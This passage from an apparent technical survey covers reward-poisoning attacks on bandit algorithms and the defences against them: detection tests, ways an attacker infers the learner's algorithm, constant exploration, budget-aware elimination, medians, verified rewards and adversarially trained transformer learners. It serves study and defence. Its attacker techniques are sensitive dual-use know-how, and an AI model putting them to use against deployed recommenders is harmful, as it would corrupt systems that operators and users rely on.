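| Attack | What happens to the arm's average | When the test raises an alarm |
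|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack on UCB | The better arm falls from 1 to −0.72 | Round 3 |
| 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy | The better arm rises from −0.67 to −0.04 | Third pull of the better arm, in round 1,000 |
| 3,800 fake ratings during the run | The rival film falls from 0.9 to 0.08 | After about 170 fake ratings |
| Poisoned starting log | The target falls from almost 1 towards 0.08 | At most about 2,300 rounds after launch |
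| Swapped actions, ten arms | The best arm falls from 1 towards 0.1 | Fourth pull of the best arm |
| Observation-free attack on UCB | The target rises from 0 to 0.8 | Around the target's 130th reward |

The two 2018 attacks can be noticed from opposite patterns in the rewards. Under UCB, a very low reward follows an unaltered one, while under epsilon-greedy, the better arm's average reward starts very low and then recovers.

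Wang and colleagues ran the 2018 attack against UCB with 10 and 30 arms, σ = 0.1 and reward gaps from a small fraction of β(1) to many times that value. The test detected the attack with high probability. In a separate comparison, it detected the attack when the learner had pulled the target arm only a few times.

They also prove that if no alarm has sounded, an arm's average after n pulls can't be more than β(1) + β(n) below its first recorded reward. So if that first reward is more than β(1) above the target's mean, the arm will eventually look better than the target, and UCB and epsilon-greedy will return to it. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and a gap of more than about 0.56, the test has at least roughly a 95% chance of catching a reliably successful attack on UCB if the run is long enough.

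This guarantee is vacuous for clicks, because β(1) is 1.56 with σ = 1/2 and two arms, while a click can exceed the target's click rate by at most 1. The test can still detect large shifts once an arm has many records, as the fake ratings show, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The limit on false alarms also depends on rewards not changing over time. News articles become stale, and a product's ratings can fall after a change of supplier. If an article's click rate dropped from 6% to 3% over several hundred thousand showings, the test would raise an alarm even though nobody had interfered. An operator would need another way to tell such changes from attacks.

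### Documented cases

None of these papers reports an attack on a bandit algorithm in a working system. The two MovieLens tests use real ratings only to set the averages, and then simulate both the rewards and the learner.

The closest real practices are click fraud and fake reviews, which Xu and colleagues mention as examples of corrupted data. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues cite researchers who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in exchange for a five-star review and sometimes also paid a commission. They promoted their own products with valid ratings, as the poisoned-log attack does. But sellers can buy reviews without knowing anything about a learning algorithm, and the example doesn't show that a bandit algorithm used the reviews.

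## Whether hiding or changing the algorithm protects the learner

An operator could respond to these attacks by keeping the learner's algorithm secret or by changing it. Secrecy gives little protection against an attacker who sees every pull and reward. Such an attacker can start with a constant margin, which works against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, and infer the algorithm from the learner's choices during the attack.

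### Inferring the algorithm from its pulls

UCB always makes the same choice given the same history. The attacker knows that history because it sees each pull and decides what reward the learner records. It can therefore run its own copy of UCB on the same data and compare that copy's choices with the learner's. Unless two arms were tied, a single mismatch rules out the version of UCB the attacker ran.

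The table below compares three versions in the running example, where the arms have means of 1 and 0 and σ = Δ_0 = 0.1. All three try each arm once and pull the better arm in round 3. They differ in when they next try the arm that looks worse.

| Exploration bonus | Return to the worse arm without an attack | Return to the better arm under the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ√(log t / N_i) | About round 73,000 | About round 129,000 |
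| √(2·log t / N_i), from Auer and colleagues | Round 7 | Round 11 |
| √(8·log t / N_i), from Rangi and colleagues | Round 5 | Round 7 |

By round 11 of the attack, the attacker knows which of the three algorithms it faces. It could also watch for a while before interfering, but the learner would meanwhile record genuine rewards from the better arm, which the attacker would have to offset later.

The attacker can learn about the algorithm from the learner's pulls, without a list of candidates. Suppose the learner returns to the better arm in round 50. If the learner is UCB with a bonus of the form B√(log t / N_i), then B must lie between 0.653 and 0.656, because a larger value would have brought the learner back sooner and a smaller one later. This version of UCB would pull the better arm again in round 51. Epsilon-greedy with ε_t = 1/t would do so only about 1% of the time, so the next pull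 would almost certainly show which of the two the learner is using.

An attacker can recognize epsilon-greedy by its random pulls, which ignore the arms' rewards. With three or more arms, these pulls go to the worst-looking arm as often as to the second best. Thompson sampling also chooses at random, but it hardly ever pulls an arm whose average is many standard deviations below the leader's. If the attacker greatly reduces an arm's reward and the learner soon pulls that arm again, the learner is probably using epsilon-greedy.

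The attacker can also estimate the exploration schedule. With ε_t = cK/t, the expected number of random pulls of each arm between rounds 100 and 10,000 is c·log 100. If c = 5, that is about 23 pulls, enough to estimate c to within about 20%. If c = 1/2, the attacker would see only two or three such pulls per arm and learn little about the schedule, but it doesn't need the schedule to calculate its changes to the rewards.

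### Where inference fails

An attacker's copy of the algorithm predicts the learner's choices only if it has the same data. If the learner started with rewards the attacker never saw, the copy's choices will differ from the learner's even when the attacker has guessed the algorithm correctly. The same happens if the learner updates once an hour and the copy updates after every pull, so the attacker would also have to work out the update times. On a site that personalises its choices, an attacker who can't see the readers' characteristics may mistake choices tailored to each reader for random exploration.

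In a related problem, an observer sees a learner's choices but not its rewards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) estimates the arms' mean rewards from these choices, using a model of the learner's algorithm. Learners that explore more are easier to learn from. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) covers choices that depend on context. One of its two methods assumes that the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that the learner's behaviour changes smoothly over time.

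Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover what the learner currently believes about the arms without knowing its exact algorithm. They assume that it chooses at random in a way close to

P_a = v((m_a − κ)/s_a),

where P_a is the probability of pulling arm a, m_a is the learner's estimate of the arm's mean and s_a is its uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the estimate gives m_a = κ + s_a·v⁻¹(P_a), and κ cancels when the observer compares two arms. The observer can calculate s_a from the pull counts if it knows the learner's prior uncertainty and the noise level. It also needs an estimate of each probability.

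The method becomes unreliable once the learner settles on one arm. If v is the normal distribution function, mistaking a probability of 30% for 31% changes v⁻¹ by 0.03, but mistaking 0.1% for 1.1% changes it by 0.8. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. An attacker who can't see the rewards would have the same difficulty, because a successful attack makes the learner settle on the target arm.

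### Exploring at a constant rate

If the learner never reduces its exploration rate ε, it picks non-target arms in at least ε(K−1)/K of the rounds on average, whatever the attacker does. On the news site with ε = 3%, each article gets about 10,000 random showings per million visits. The 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy would have to change the two better articles' rewards by a total of about 760 in the first million visits, and by at least 600 in every million after that.

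In a short run, an attacker can need a smaller budget against a constant exploration rate than against a falling one. For example, the schedule of Auer and colleagues with c = 5 makes more random pulls than a constant 3% rate until about the eight-millionth visit. In the long run, a constant rate protects the learner from an attacker whose budget grows more slowly than T, because that budget eventually becomes too small for the attack.

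Zuo turns this into a guarantee. Under the "smoothed response", the learner pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability p = ε/K and otherwise pulls the leader. This is epsilon-greedy with a constant ε. If all rewards, including altered ones, stay between 0 and 1 and the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T, then for large enough T the learner earns at least

(1 − ε)·T·μ* − o(T)

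with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Zuo calls the guaranteed share of the best possible reward, 1 − ε, the competitive ratio.

The proof uses the fact that an attacker with budget C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. Each arm collects at least about pT rewards, so the shift eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the arms, and the learner identifies the best one.

Zuo doesn't use regret as the measure because He and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause linear regret with a budget about the size of the learner's regret on clean data. The smoothed response has linear regret even without an attack. On the news site, exploring at 3% loses about 600 clicks per million visits.

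Zuo tested the defence over 100,000 rounds on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed each reward of 1 from the better arm to 0 until the budget ran out. Zuo found that a learner that explores more identifies the better arm sooner but loses more in the long run.

If rewards match their averages, the budget lasts for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm, since half of those pulls give no reward anyway. The learner then needs about 1,333 unaltered rewards from that arm to raise the arm's average from 0 to 0.2. The better arm therefore takes the lead after about 3,333 pulls, or about 3,333/p rounds.

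| Exploration probability p | Better arm takes the lead | Share of best possible reward under attack | Share without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Not within the run | 41% | 99% |
| 0.05 | Around round 67,000 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1 | Around round 33,000 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.2 | Around round 17,000 | 82% | 88% |

With p = 0.01, the competitive ratio is 98%, but the learner earns only 41% because the run is too short for the guarantee to apply. The best rate against this attack is about 18%, which would be wasteful if no attack came.

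Zuo's other defence, the "quantal response", is named after a model of imperfect decisions in behavioural economics. The learner divides each arm's average by the highest average and pulls the arm with a probability proportional to exp(λ × this ratio). A larger λ means less exploration. For a fixed λ, every arm has a minimum probability of being pulled, so Zuo can prove the same kind of guarantee.

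However, this learner explores an arm less often when the arm looks worse, which helps the attacker. With λ = 5 and no attack, it would pull the worse arm in about 5% of rounds, much like the smoothed response with p = 0.05. If the attacker reduces the better arm's average to 0, the learner pulls that arm in only 0.7% of rounds. The attacker could then hide the better arm for all 100,000 rounds by changing about 335 rewards, a third of its budget.

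### Attackers who act before or after the pull

Random choices protect a learner much better when the attacker must act before the learner picks an arm, as in the setting of Lykouris and colleagues. Their attacker still knows how likely the learner is to pull each arm and sees every arm's true reward. The size of the attack in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the learner doesn't pull that arm.

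Suppose the learner pulls the best arm in a random 1% of rounds, and an attacker wants to falsify every reward the learner receives from it. An attacker who acts before the pull must change the arm's reward in every round, while one who acts after the pull can make the same change in only that 1% of rounds.

An attacker who knows UCB's exact rule can predict which arm it will pull, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker acts before or after the pull. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about deterministic learners in general. Hiding such a rule could therefore help against an attacker who must act before the pull, but only until the attacker infers the rule.

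Lykouris and colleagues' learner switches at random between a fast copy and a slow copy of an elimination algorithm, so that only a small part of the corruption reaches the slow one. An attacker who sees which arm is pulled can defeat this by making the fast copy eliminate the best arm. Any later pull of that arm then comes from the slow copy, and the attacker can use its budget on exactly those rewards. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends this multi-layer method to a continuous range of options, and its guarantee for the method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the current choice.

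Rangi and colleagues note that an attacker who acts first needs a budget proportional to T to cause linear regret in BARBAR, a randomised learner that Gupta and colleagues published in 2019. An attacker who acts after the pull needs a much smaller budget to cause linear regret in any learner, about the size of the regret the learner would have without an attack.

### Preparing for a given attack budget

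A learner can also allow for the attack in its confidence intervals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, do this for an attacker who acts after seeing the pull. If the learner knows an upper limit C on the attacker's budget, it pulls all remaining arms equally often. After N pulls of each, it eliminates any arm whose average is below the highest by more than

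2·(√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N).

The first term allows for chance and the second for the attack. With high probability, the learner never eliminates the best arm. Its regret is of the order of

Σ log T / g_i + KC,

where g_i is arm i's shortfall against the best arm and the sum covers all the inferior arms.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid the KC term. Suppose one unknown arm always gives a small reward x and the others give nothing. The attacker changes each x to 0, which it can do C/x times. The learner may have to pull about half of the arms C/x times each before it finds the rewarding one. Each wrong pull loses x, so the total loss is about KC/2.

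In Zuo's test, with C set to 1,000 and δ = K/T, this learner would pull each arm about 13,800 times before eliminating the worse one. It would earn about 92% of the best possible reward under the attack and 94% without it, compared with at most 82% under attack for the smoothed response. But it has to be given the attacker's budget, because if the true budget is much larger than C, the attacker can make it permanently eliminate the best arm.

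Wang and colleagues also designed learners that don't know the budget. Their regret bounds, without logarithmic factors, are as follows:

| Method | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| Phases that assume smaller and smaller budgets | √(KT) + KC² |
| Choosing among learners with different assumed budgets, using the selection algorithm CORRAL | KC√T |
| The same, using EXP3.P | √(KC)·T^(2/3) |

In the first method, each phase is twice as long as the one before. In the early phases, the learner assumes the attacker has a large budget, so it eliminates arms only on strong evidence. In a later phase, it may assume too small a budget and eliminate the best arm, but by then each arm has so many pulls that the attacker can cause this only if a nearly equally good arm remains.

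For a fixed number of arms, the first two bounds grow more slowly than T only if the budget grows more slowly than √T. The third does so even if the budget grows almost as fast as T^(2/3). All three learners have more regret on clean data than UCB does. Wang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, because a learner whose clean regret grows only logarithmically can't limit its regret to a power of log T plus a power of C.

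The experiments used ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds and with attack budgets of up to 9,000. Learners designed for attackers who act first did well without an attack, did poorly against a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. Among the learners that didn't know the budget, only those that chose among several assumed budgets kept their regret sublinear at 9,000.

The theory does not guarantee this result, because with ten arms and a budget of 9,000, the bounds in the table exceed the total number of rounds. The attack was also the one Jun and colleagues designed for UCB, with Δ_0 = 0.1. An attacker who knew that the learner eliminates arms might change the rewards differently and do more damage.

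### Replacing averages with medians

*Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) limits how often the attacker can alter rewards, but not by how much. In each round, there is a fixed probability that the attacker can change the reward. Epsilon-greedy and UCB fail in this setting when they use average rewards, because one enormous change can outweigh thousands of genuine rewards. A median shifts only slightly if most of the rewards are genuine.

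For epsilon-greedy, Guan and colleagues replace the average reward with the median and set the exploration constant c high enough. UCB needs a further change because an attacker can make the best arm's first reward extremely low. That single reward is then the arm's median, and UCB never pulls the arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore add scheduled exploration, which pulls each arm a number of times proportional to log t, regardless of its rewards.

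Both learners keep their regret logarithmic if the attack probability is low enough. For normally distributed rewards, it must be below

Φ(g/(4σ)) − 1/2,

where g is the gap between the two best arms and Φ is the normal distribution function. This comes to about 10% if the gap equals σ and 19% if it is twice as large. It can never exceed 50%.

In simulations with ten arms, a gap of 2σ and changes of up to 1,800, the two median-based learners had logarithmic regret at attack probabilities of 12.5% and 30%. The 30% rate is above the guaranteed limit. Every other learner in the main comparison had linear regret, including a UCB that used medians without the extra exploration. Guan and colleagues also tested their learners on radio hardware. Over 2,000 rounds, the receiving radio chose one of five channels for each transmission while a jammer disrupted some transmissions. Both learners eventually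 chose the best channel every time.

Medians offer little protection against the 2018 attacks, which alter nearly every reward from the better arms. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that defence is impossible if the attacker can act in every round. Medians also wouldn't work on the news site. Most showings get no click, so the median is 0 for every article and the learner couldn't tell the articles apart.

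### Verifying some of the rewards

A learner can resist an attacker with an unlimited budget if it has some rewards the attacker can't change. Rangi and colleagues let the learner verify a reward, for example through a secure channel or an audit. In their simplest method, the learner verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with a failure probability of at most 1/T. From then on it pulls only that arm and ignores all rewards, so altering them has no effect.

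This keeps the expected regret logarithmic and requires a number of verified rewards of the order of

Σ log T / g_i².

Rangi and colleagues prove that restoring logarithmic regret requires a number of verified rewards that grows at least as fast as log T. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 130 verified rewards for Zuo's test and about 43,000 for a million visits to the news site, where the gaps are much smaller. Rangi and colleagues also give a version of UCB that mixes verified exploration with exploitation, because the simple method has a small chance of never leaving the test phase.

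A fixed limit on verification weakens the protection. If the learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker has no budget limit, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of T√(K/B). With three arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verified rewards, that is about 17,000, ignoring the constant factor. If the attacker has a budget of C and must act before the pull, Rangi and colleagues' algorithm can keep regret to the order of the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring factors of K and log T.

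### Training a learner against attackers

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a small transformer called AT-DPT to act as the learner. It reads the record of past pulls and rewards and chooses the next arm. During training it plays 200 bandit problems, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the network's true reward while the network learns to pick the best arm from the falsified records.

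Sasnauskas and colleagues trained separate attackers against different learners, then tested each attacker on all the learners. The test problems have five arms with means between 0 and 1, σ = 0.3 and 500 rounds. The attacker has a 40% chance to alter each reward, which it does by adding an amount fixed for each arm. Its budget limits these amounts. The table shows the average regret.

| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained on this learner | Attacker trained on AT-DPT |
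|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 104.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 106.3 |

AT-DPT has an advantage over the other learners because it was trained on problems like those in the test. But it has no proven guarantee, and it is vulnerable to kinds of attack that weren't in its training. When the attacker could adapt to the learner's past choices, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1, about the same as Thompson sampling's 90.2. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack to 21.3.

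The attacker trained on AT-DPT did more damage to UCB and Thompson sampling than the attackers trained specifically on them, so hiding that the learner was UCB would not have protected it in this test. The AT-DPT attacker may have done more damage because it had to learn stronger changes to the rewards to affect a more robust learner.
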